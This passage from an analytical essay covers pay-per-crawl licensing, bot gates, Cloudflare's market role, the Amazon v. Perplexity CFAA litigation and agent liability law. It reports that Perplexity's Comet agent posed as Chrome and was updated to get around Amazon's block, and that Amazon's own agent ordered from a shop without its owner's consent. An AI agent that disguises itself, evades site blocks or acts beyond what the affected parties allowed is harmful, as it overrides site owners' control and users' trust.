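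A price per request doesn't settle what the buyer may do with the page afterward. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format for stating those terms. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a license file, which might allow free use with attribution or require payment each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses it in an answer. Crawlers can ignore this file, as they can the rest of robots.txt, unless a gate checks for a license. Cloudflare's customers can also put their licensing terms in the 402 reply, PPC Land reported in August 2025. TollBit sells publishers a "bot & agent paywall" and combines it with licensing. Its *State of the Bots* (2026) appears alongside a product that licenses pages to AI companies for use in answers.

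Payment per use is fairer than payment per fetch to a publisher whose article is fetched once and appears in a thousand answers, but it is harder to check. Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Use, buyers report the uses they pay for (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). A gate can count fetches but not uses inside the buyer's system, so publishers still have to rely on buyers' voluntary honesty, which gates were supposed to make unnecessary.

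### How much agents pay

Because x402 payments appear on public blockchains, outsiders can add them up. Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments between May 2025 and September 2026. Much of this wasn't trade. After Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained.

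Most of the rest probably came from ordinary scripts. A scheduled program and an AI agent leave the same record, so Hodge set two tests. The looser one accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller. About $1.9 million (7.5% of the money) passed the looser test, and about $154,000 (0.6%) passed the stricter one. Hodge puts the current volume from agents at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Sixteen months at that rate would total $80,000 to $176,000, so the stricter test seems closer to the truth. But both tests would miss an agent that buys the same thing from the same seller at a fixed price, which is a reasonable way for an agent to behave.

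Visa's figures, from the data company Artemis, are smaller, partly because they stop in April 2026. They show x402 handling $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments, excluding test payments and sham trades. That averages about 14 cents per payment, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. A newer protocol from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo had handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

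None of these totals separates out payments for reading web pages. There seem to be no public figures for how much publishers have earned from pay per crawl, or for the share of visiting agents that pay.

Rijo reports that direct deals between AI companies and publishers are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest groups. A deal at that maximum is worth about $4.2 million a month, nearly 400 times Hodge's highest monthly figure for agents. A publisher selling pages at $0.001 each would need 50 billion fetches a year to match it. So far, a gate looks more useful for negotiating such deals than for collecting fees, and a small site has little bargaining power.

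The figures are low partly because most agents aren't equipped to pay. When Cloudflare announced wallets for agents, it pointed out that agents have no stable identity to open an account with and no built-in means of payment. They often hand the job back to a person.

### Refusal and friction

Most sites that restrict agents don't charge them. They refuse them or slow them down, and there are several ways to do so.

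A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. The shop enforces it on its own server, so it can cover all agents together, unlike the limit in a permission manifest. Signatures also let the shop set a limit for each operator, so that one company's agents don't use up everyone else's share.

Human-verification tests such as CAPTCHAs suit a form that only people should fill in, but they are less suitable for a shop that wants to sell to customers who send browser agents.

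Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle before it gets the page. The server sends a random string, and the computer must find a number that, when combined with the string and put through a fixed scrambling function, gives a result starting with, say, 20 zeros in binary. The computer can only guess, which takes about a million tries (2^20) on average. The server checks the answer with one calculation. At a million guesses a second, a person waits about one second per page.

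If a proof-of-work puzzle takes one second per page, a crawler that copies ten million pages needs about 116 days of computing on one processor, which costs about $56 at an assumed 2 cents per processor-hour. A toll of $0.001 a page would cost the same crawler $10,000, and the site would receive the money. Proof-of-work can protect a server from a careless flood of requests, but a puzzle easy enough for an old phone won't deter a company that really wants the pages.

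Sites can also make the permitted route more attractive. A shop might slow down automated visits to its ordinary pages and offer an API that returns sizes, prices and stock in one reply. The agent finishes sooner, and the shop knows who is asking. In the first section's table, this makes option B better as well as option A worse, which reduces the risk that the agent leaves for a rival.

### How many sites have a gate

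Many popular sites have no barrier to bots, at least on their homepages. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through without a block or a challenge, 2.4% stopped all ten, and the rest stopped some.

DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. The test also covered only homepages, and a shop has good reason to leave its homepage open and guard its login page. DataDome has some evidence that login pages need guarding, since AI requests to those pages on its customers' sites rose more than eightfold between January and June.

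Intermediaries run some of the largest gates. Briefly's *Cloudflare Has Blocked 416 Billion AI Bot Requests Since July 1*, which summarizes an interview with Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince, reports that the company had blocked that many requests since July 1, 2025. Site owners who use such a network can get a gate by changing a setting, or without doing anything if the network blocks bots by default.

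### Shutting out the wrong visitors

Gates sometimes refuse people by mistake, and even a low error rate affects many of them. On the sites of DataDome's customers, people made 73.4% of requests in the year to June 2026, and AI agents made 1.25%. At those rates, a gate that stopped every AI agent and wrongly refused 1% of human requests would turn away, out of every million requests, 12,500 from agents and about 7,300 from people.

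These errors fall more often on people who use software to read or operate a page for them, because they are more likely to look automated and to find a visual puzzle impossible. Supporters of signatures reply that a recognized tool could sign its requests and skip the puzzle. This would help users of well-known products more than someone running a homemade script, who can publish a key but has no reputation attached to it. A site can limit the harm by checking visitors only at steps where abuse would do serious damage, such as creating an account, and by giving people another way in when the check fails.

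A gate that works as planned can still cost the owner money. squirrelscan's *HTTP 402 for crawlers* points out that a toll meant for a training crawler that takes thousands of pages may also fall on an assistant fetching one page for its user. Manic (2026), in *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You*, raises the worry that a site that charges may disappear from AI answers. Cloudflare itself tells site owners, in *宣佈推出 Monetization Gateway*, that agents act for paying customers and that blocking the agents means blocking those customers.

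The stationery shop can estimate whether a toll is worthwhile. Suppose one agent visit in 200 leads to a sale with a profit of $4, so an average visit is worth 2 cents, and the shop considers charging one cent per visit. If a share *d* of agents would leave rather than pay, and the rest would buy as often as before, an average visit would be worth 3(1 − *d*) cents with the toll. That is more than 2 cents only if *d* is below one third. The toll is risky for a shop whose rivals sell the same stress ball. A newspaper with an exclusive story risks much less, and it may earn almost nothing from an agent that reads for free.

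Supporters can reply that a site need not treat every agent alike. Its owner can charge an operator's training crawler and admit its assistant, provided the operator keeps the two separate and identifies them honestly.

### A few companies in the middle

Most site owners will buy signature checks and payment systems rather than write their own, probably from a company that already handles their traffic. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss and colleagues, and nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers. It helped write the identification draft, sets the default rules for many sites, and bills the crawlers. The Internet Governance Project (2025) called Cloudflare's combination of default blocking and a marketplace a new phase of "data enclosure", by analogy with the fencing of common land.

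Cloudflare's defaults give it a good deal of power because they set the policy for owners who never change the settings. In July 2026 it announced that from September 15 it would block AI training bots on pages with advertising unless the owner chose otherwise (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). The change would also cover crawlers that combine search with training or agent use. It would apply to new customers, new sites and all existing free customers (Сизов, 2026, *Нова політика Cloudflare змушує компанії зі штучним інтелектом платити видавцям за контент*).

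Cloudflare (2025) defended its approach in its annual founders' letter by arguing that the web's old business model is failing and that restrictions on bots are already producing a market to replace it. This is a reason to restrict bots, but it doesn't explain why one company should run the restrictions for so many sites.

A better reply is that the technology is open. A shop can check signatures itself, without registering anywhere, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation oversees x402. There is also some competition, since Amazon's cloud business added x402 charging in June 2026, according to The Defiant. But The Sociable's *Cloudflare and AWS push for a new payment model* (2026) puts the two companies' combined share at nearly a quarter of global internet traffic, so even with a second company offering charging, very few companies make much of the decision. Open standards make it easier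 for an owner to leave an intermediary, but they don't help an owner who never looks at the settings.

### Gates and rival agents

A platform that runs its own agent can use access controls to keep out competitors. Amazon blocks Meta's Muse and has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. Meanwhile, Amazon's own agent, Buy For Me, was placing orders in Sarah Burzio's shop without her agreement.

Amazon can point to some real differences. It removed a merchant's products from Buy For Me when she asked, but Meta declined a similar request from Amazon. Security is also a legitimate reason to refuse an agent that logs into customers' accounts. But a platform can give this reason even when it isn't the main one, and a store as large as Amazon can turn agents away with less fear that its users will shop elsewhere, which Burzio's shop could not do.

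One remedy would be to require a dominant platform to publish its conditions and admit any agent that meets them. Signatures would make this rule easier to enforce, since a regulator could send two agents that behave identically under different names and compare how the site treats them. Rivals would also need an API with comparable data and terms, because the platform's own agent can read the product database directly and may never go through the site's admission checks.

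Site owners can't easily refuse Google, because it accounts for about 88% of referral traffic, according to Weiss and colleagues, and its main crawler gathers pages for both ordinary search and AI features. They estimate that Google therefore has access to about twice as much information as other leading AI companies. Google has replied that a separate control, Google-Extended, lets owners keep their content out of AI training and some Gemini products without affecting their place in search. But as Сизов notes, the main crawler also supplies the AI summaries within search, so an owner can't use a gate to block the summaries and still allow ordinary search. If other companies have to pay or stay out, gates may strengthen Google, which is best placed to ignore them.

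James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, sees a role for competition law when platforms obtain access to another company's website (PYMNTS, *AI Scrapers Drain Publisher Traffic as Antitrust Questions Mount*, 2026). Publishers also want legal help against smaller scrapers. In September 2026, more than 300 publishing executives planned to press Congress to crack down on bots that take content without permission (Guaglione, *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*, 2026).

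## The view that an agent has its user's rights of access

A site that gates agents treats an agent as a visitor that needs its own permission. Defenders of browser agents reply that the visitor is the account holder, and that the agent is software she has chosen, like her browser. On this view, a shop that gives her access has no separate right to decide what software she uses to read its pages and press its buttons.

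*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues for this view at length. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed it with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organizations. They worry that if a site can make it unlawful to supply browsing software it dislikes, it can also forbid password managers, which type for people, and screen readers, which read pages aloud to them. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because their product changed the experience of visiting Facebook.

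A user's own software can also protect her from the site. EFF recalls that ProPublica journalists wrote a program to pose as an Amazon shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's algorithm was hiding the best deals from many customers. A shopper may send an agent because she doesn't want the page to steer her. Perplexity made a similar argument when Amazon objected to its agent. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it complained that Amazon cares more about showing ads and sponsored results. Some AI operators extend this reasoning to robots.txt, which they say may not bind a program that fetches a page at a user's request.

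The comparison with a screen reader is weaker for an agent that makes choices. A screen reader passes on what is on the page, while an agent told to buy a good stress ball chooses the ball, using a model that another company runs. Perplexity has used two conflicting analogies for its agent. CX Dive reported that the company publicly defended the user's "right to hire labor, to have an assistant", but in court it compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. The argument for automatic access works only if the agent is a tool like the browser, because a hired assistant is a separate person, and a shop that welcomes the employer can still turn the assistant away.

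### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading test of the argument is Amazon's lawsuit over the Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon alleges that Comet instead presented itself as Google Chrome and worked inside customers' accounts.

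According to Schwarz in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon then blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, the technical traits by which a server can recognize a program. Perplexity released an update that got around the block. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, 2025, and sued on November 4 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful.

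On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it the following week (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

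At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that he thought much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. On August 4, Tung and two other judges vacated the injunction. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

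### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

The decision depended on how the Assistant works. Suppose a Comet user who is logged in to Amazon asks for a stress ball the size of a softball:

1. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon. It sends along a cookie, a string of characters by which Amazon recognizes her account.
2. The Assistant, which also runs on her computer, takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request.
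3. Perplexity's AI systems work out what to do next, such as opening the second search result, and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.
5. The cycle repeats until the ball is in the basket or the order is complete.

Amazon's servers therefore exchange messages only with the user's computer. EFF adds that her password stays on her device.

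According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show under the federal statute that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The judges addressed only whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer.

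The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which the judges read to mean a person or a company. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so whoever gained access had to be either the user or Perplexity. They chose the user because access means entering a computer system, and only her browser had communicated with Amazon's. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but that alone did not amount to entry.

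They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were committing a crime, its users might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime merely for asking an agent to shop.

Instructions alone might not count as entry, since someone who watches your screen on a video call and tells you what to click has not entered Amazon's system. But with Comet, software does the clicking for the user on Perplexity's instructions. That is closer to a technician operating her computer remotely, and many people would say the technician had accessed whatever he opened. The judges said that on a different record, a company's control over its agent might amount to entry.

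### Why Facebook v. Power Ventures didn't decide the case

Judge Chesney had relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about Power Ventures, whose website gathered a person's updates from several social networks. Power entered Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and used them to send promotional messages, continuing after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that after the letter, Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that Chesney was the first judge to apply this rule to AI agents.

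The appeals judges left the 2016 decision standing but found two differences between the cases. Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The earlier court had also assumed that Power accessed Facebook and spent most of its analysis on permission. The August decision makes access a separate requirement, which a site must show before the court considers permission.

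A third case, over a browser extension made by BrandTotal, had the opposite outcome from Power's. The extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's Assistant is more active because it causes new requests, but neither company's servers contacted the site's.

| Case | What the company did | Whose computers contacted the site | Result under the federal statute |
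|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures (2016) | Entered Facebook accounts after Facebook objected | The company's | Violation |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | Copied public profiles after LinkedIn objected | The company's | Probably no violation, because the pages were public |
| BrandTotal (2022) | Collected data already sent to the user | The user's | No access by the company |
| Perplexity (2026) | Chose actions inside the user's browser | The user's | Probably no access by the company |

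EFF wanted the judges to follow the hiQ case, since anyone can look at most of Amazon's pages without logging in. That argument covers browsing for products, but it is much weaker for an agent that reads a customer's past orders. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the law professor Orin Kerr asks the harder question of whether a login is a legal barrier when a shop uses accounts mainly to keep track of customers, as many do. The passwords in earlier cases protected something private, such as messages. Amazon's login seems to serve both purposes, and the judges didn't have to settle the question.

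### What the ruling left open

The August decision is narrower than its headlines. The judges were predicting who would win on the evidence so far, and they wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They decided only what counts as access under the two anti-hacking laws, not whether Perplexity is liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass). A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service.

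In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision as better law than the injunction it replaced, but thinks Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". In a comment on the post, Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and, as Goldman understands the facts, relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, so Amazon may still win on a different one.

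Winning under the anti-hacking law may not protect a company from other claims. After the company hiQ succeeded on appeal, a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon has moved in the same direction with an amended complaint, filed on September 21, 2026, that *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes as relying on contract law. Amazon also alleges that a statement Perplexity made to the appeals court doesn't match what Perplexity's servers did. If the mismatch concerns whether those servers contacted Amazon directly, the fact that decided the appeal is in dispute again.

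### Agents that run on their operators' servers

Many agents don't work through the user's computer. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has its own virtual computer. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on an agent like this, so any answer about whether such agents have their users' rights of access is an inference from the court's reasoning.

If a user sends Muse to buy the stress ball, Meta's machine opens the page, submits the login and sends each click to Amazon. This case lacks the fact that helped Perplexity most and looks much more like Power Ventures. Amazon would have a better chance of proving that Meta accessed its computers, especially since Meta has already declined a request to keep Muse away. Amazon would still have to prove loss and lack of authorization.

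Meta could answer that the user is operating a borrowed computer, just as she would operate her own. Goldman mentions a copyright precedent that might help, the Cablevision case, which concerned a remote video-recording service. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. Even so, an operator that runs its agent on its own servers after a clear refusal probably takes a much greater legal risk than Perplexity did.

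Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage developers to build agents that run through users' browsers and devices. This would be an odd result, because moving the browser from Meta's cloud to a laptop need not change what the model can see in the account or what it can buy.

### Whose errand is it?

Kerr (2026) takes a different approach in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, which was written before the decision. He argues that someone who borrows a password has the account holder's permission only while acting as her agent. He once gave his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and he considers her access fully authorized. In his view, a person who buys a password from a customer and uses it for his own profit is in the same position as one who stole it.

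Wu (2026) develops this into a rule for AI in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*. Courts would presume that an agent doing its user's task has the same permission to use a site as its user, whichever computer the agent runs on. The site could defeat the presumption by showing that the agent's operator had used the session for its own ends. For example, the presumption would cover an agent that reads a customer's old orders to find out which size of stress ball she bought last time, but the site could defeat it by showing that the operator kept the order history to sell advertising.

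This distinction reflects what users and sites care about better than a browser's location does, but it is harder to apply because the site never sees the user's instruction. Wu replies that the site can study the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. A stationery shop, unlike Amazon, can't afford to sue an operator to find out what happened to its customers' order histories.

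Wu's rule would also excuse Comet's disguise. Amazon blocked the software but left the customer's login valid, so Wu sees the block as a term of service written in code. If courts agreed, a site could still try to keep agents out of its customers' accounts, but it couldn't use anti-hacking law against an operator that got past the block while acting for a customer. The gates described in the previous section would then depend more on how well they were engineered, and on any protection contract law added.

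### Amazon's side

Amazon's position had support in the existing case law. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, published on the day of the June hearing, said that Amazon would probably win and probably should. It also argued that Amazon's real interests were in property and contract, and that the anti-hacking law was a poor way to protect them.

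Security is the most serious of those interests. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity says it stores credentials only on the user's device. Both statements can be true, since a company may reserve rights its software doesn't use. But an update can change the software, and Chesney found that Comet had sent private account details to Perplexity's servers to carry out users' requests. The appeals judges were not persuaded by the security argument, and they considered Amazon's other evidence of harm, that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, rather weak and abstract. They were judging the evidence Amazon had presented, and a documented theft of account data could lead to a different result.

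Perplexity's choice to pass its agent off as Chrome is harder to defend than the agent itself. A user's right to send software to a site would not necessarily give the software's maker a right to disguise it. Schwarz reads the October letter as not ruling out an agent that identified itself, although Amazon has also said that it repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. Agents that identify themselves are also easier to block, so supporters of user access could propose that agents do so in exchange for a rule that sites may not refuse them just for being agents.

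Amazon also claims a business's ordinary right to decide whom it works with. It compares Comet and Muse to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Amazon's own Buy For Me tool better, because that tool came between Sarah Burzio and the people who wanted her stress balls, as a delivery app comes between a restaurant and its diners. A Comet user buys directly from Amazon through her own account.

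Still, an agent can cost the site money even when the customer is happy. Amazon pointed out in its letter that Comet didn't offer to add items to a pending delivery, an option that reduces the number of shipments. Other site owners have similar worries about control, and News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that the decision weakened owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026)).

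Wu replies that Amazon could not accept its own rule. If a site's objection were enough to expose an AI company to federal liability, any retailer that objected to Amazon's Buy For Me could use the same rule against Amazon.

### Terms of service as a lever on users

If the user is the one who accesses the site, she is also the one who breaks its rules. Schwarz notes that Amazon's provisions on agents address users who deploy or allow them, rather than companies like Perplexity. Amazon could suspend those users' accounts, and according to Schwarz it did so at first, then reversed course. Wu finds nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon has closed any Assistant user's account.

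A shop might hesitate to threaten to close the accounts of customers who use agents, because too many of them might leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer brings in a profit of $60 a year when she shops in person and $50 when she sends an agent, because the agent ignores the ads. If a share *r* of these customers leave after the threat and the rest go back to shopping in person, the average profit becomes 60(1 − *r*), which exceeds $50 only if *r* is below one sixth. A successful suit against the agent's maker could stop every customer from using it without the shop threatening any of them.

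The threat also works only if the shop knows who is using an agent, which is difficult when the browser is disguised. The shop must also be able to take away something the user would miss. Amazon can close an account that holds years of orders and a Prime membership. Burzio could not do anything similar to the people behind the buyforme.amazon addresses, who may never have seen her terms.

Goldman thinks no rule fully resolves the conflict between the interests of site owners and users. Site owners need some legal power to refuse visitors, if only to stop hostile attacks, and they will predictably claim more than they need. But if courts enforce every posted restriction against users, ordinary people could face serious legal trouble for failing to check whether a site allows the way they visit it. An agent comparing prices at 40 shops could put its user under 40 sets of terms in a few minutes,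 and she is unlikely to have read any.

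## The view that the law should act on the people behind the agent

People who would rely mainly on the law want it to act on the companies that develop and run agents. Few users will read the terms of every site their agents visit, but the company that runs an agent could build that check once for all of them. Fines don't deter a model, but they can deter these companies, which can retrain the model, restrict its tools or withdraw it. Penalizing them may therefore be the closest an outsider can come to changing the agent.

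Some supporters go further and question whether site owners should have to adapt to badly made agents at all. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

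A version of the stationery example shows why changing one site at a time can be wasteful. Suppose an agent orders the wrong size ten times a year at each of 10,000 shops, and each mistake costs the shop $4, for a total loss of $400,000 a year. Each shop could spend $20 a year checking the agent's orders by hand to avoid losing $40, but together the shops would spend $200,000. It would be cheaper for the operator to run a size check inside the agent for $50,000. This reverses the pothole simulation in the first section, where repairing one road helped 300 cars, because here one change to the agent helps 10,000 shops.

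The operator won't spend the $50,000 unless it has to bear enough of the loss. If every shop claimed its $40, the operator would owe $400,000 and would build the check. If only one in ten did, it would owe $40,000, and paying the claims would cost less than building the check. Few owners would sue over $40, which is a good argument for letting a regulator act on behalf of all of them.

However, developers can't know what every site owner wants. Amazon refuses Meta's shopping agent and Shopify admits it, so no single change to the agent would suit both. Duties on developers work best against conduct that almost every site owner would object to, such as breaking into a server. For conduct that only some owners object to, each owner still has to state what they allow.

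### The arithmetic of deterrence

An operator that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a breach is worth 10 and the penalty is 100, the operator obeys only when the chance of detection is above 10%.

Detection here requires the shop to notice the breach, trace the agent to a person or company, and prove its case. Suppose the shop notices 60% of breaches and always wins once it knows whom to sue. If it can trace every agent it notices, the expected penalty is 60 and the operator obeys. If the agents instead run on rented cloud machines and are disguised as ordinary browsers, the shop may be able to trace only one in ten. The chance of detection then falls to 6% and the expected penalty to 6, which makes the breach profitable.

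Lawmakers could respond with a larger penalty. If the operator has a 6% chance of having to pay, a penalty of 167 would be enough. But if the shop can trace only one agent in a hundred, that chance falls to 0.6% and the penalty has to be above 1,666. An operator with assets of 500 can't pay that, so its expected loss is at most 3 (0.6% of 500), however large the penalty.

Better identification has a much larger effect. If signed requests let the shop trace half the agents it notices, the chance of detection rises to 30%, and a penalty of 34 is enough. Supporters of liability therefore have a strong reason to want signed requests too, and perhaps to want the law to require them.

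### Users, operators and developers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the common law of agency, a principal must honor what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. If courts treated software the same way, a customer who sent an agent to buy a stress ball would be bound by the order, whichever ball it chose. A principal can sue a human agent for disloyalty or carelessness, but would recover nothing by suing a program that has no assets.

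*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the companies behind AI agents should answer for them. It warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their own liability for what it does. Another reason to hold the companies liable is that an agent with no assets has nothing to lose from a fine. Some scholars, however, have concluded that the law will eventually have to treat very independent agents as legal persons.

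*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a rule that would make those who design, deploy and supervise agents liable for foreseeable harm. It also cites an argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. The best target depends on who can prevent the harm, who can pay for it and who can be found:

| | Can they prevent the harm? | Can they pay? | Can a site find them? |
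|---|---|---|---|
| User | Partly: chooses the task and budget, but sees few of the agent's steps | Usually only small sums | Often, through an account or delivery address |
| Operator | Usually: sets the tools, spending limits and confirmation steps | Varies widely | Yes, if the agent identifies itself |
| Developer | Often: can retrain the model and test it before release | Often, if it is a large company | Yes, if the site can tell which model the agent uses |

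When an agent makes an everyday mistake, the operator is usually the best party for the law to act on first. Sarah Burzio, the stationery shop owner, could tell from the email addresses that Amazon had sent the orders. Amazon could have corrected the listings and could easily have paid for the refunds. Its customers could not have known that the listings were wrong.

Proving fault may still be difficult. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law's tests for AI are how much control the user had and how far the developer could foresee the harm. Agents weaken both tests, because the user didn't choose the particular action and the developer may never have imagined it.

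*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes to judge the agent's design instead. Under its "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer takes reasonable care if the system's structure enforces the norms of genuine cooperation. The agent might have to check the user's constraints before acting, and keep logs that show when it departed from the task. A court could then ask whether the design required the agent to confirm a large payment. Judging whether the model's output was reasonable would take machine-learning expertise that most judges and juries lack.

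The proposal responds partly to reports that personal agents committed their users to large sponsorship payments. But it would protect users better than shops, because an agent can confirm every step with its user and still overload a shop's server. To protect shops as well, the standard could require agents to read and follow a site's posted rules.

Product liability law can make a developer liable without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that a producer is strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as the system learns after release. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect. But under the directive, individuals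 can claim compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, so it wouldn't help a shop that had only lost money on refunds. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another route, unjust enrichment, under which a court can take away profits a company made unfairly at someone else's expense. It calls the lack of established doctrine for failures by autonomous agents an open challenge. The resulting uncertainty weakens deterrence, since an operator that expects a 50% chance of losing in court will treat a penalty of 100 as if it were 50.

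### When a posted rule gains legal force

A law can also attach consequences to a site's own signal. European copyright law does this for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. For a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI training, it works like this:

1. The law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use.
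2. For content on the public web, the rightsholder can make the reservation in machine-readable form.
3. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations.
4. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as defined in RFC 9309.
5. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails in its duties under the Act.

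A line in robots.txt can therefore turn permitted copying into copying that needs a license. But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) calls using robots.txt to reserve rights controversial, because it wasn't designed for that. According to COMMUNIA (2025), which took part in drafting the code, the chair insisted on robots.txt because it was the only international standard available. COMMUNIA and rightsholders wanted a full commitment to every standard that might emerge later.

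The final code does include other machine-readable methods if a recognized standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission has since consulted on which methods should qualify.

The promise on robots.txt covers crawlers that a company runs itself or has others run for it. It doesn't cover material that somebody else scraped independently, although copyright law still applies to that material. The promise therefore only partly addresses publishers' complaints about AI companies using third-party archives. It also applies only to data mining and model training, so it gives no legal force to a shop's request that a browser agent confirm a product's size.

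In the United States, a publisher has tried to get similar force from a law against breaking digital locks. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and CNET, alleged that OpenAI's training crawler had ignored its robots.txt files. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids anyone to "circumvent" a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. On December 15, 2025, the federal judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed the claim for two reasons:

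- Robots.txt doesn't control access. Under the statute, a measure does so if a visitor must apply some information or process, with the owner's authority, to get in. A crawler can simply open the page. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass".
- Ignoring the file isn't circumvention, which requires an act that disables or defeats the measure, such as decryption.

Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case in which a court treated a robots.txt file as a technological measure. The file's instructions had legal force because software enforced them, preventing people from viewing old pages in the Wayback Machine, an online archive. Even so, the court said that its finding shouldn't apply to every robots.txt file.

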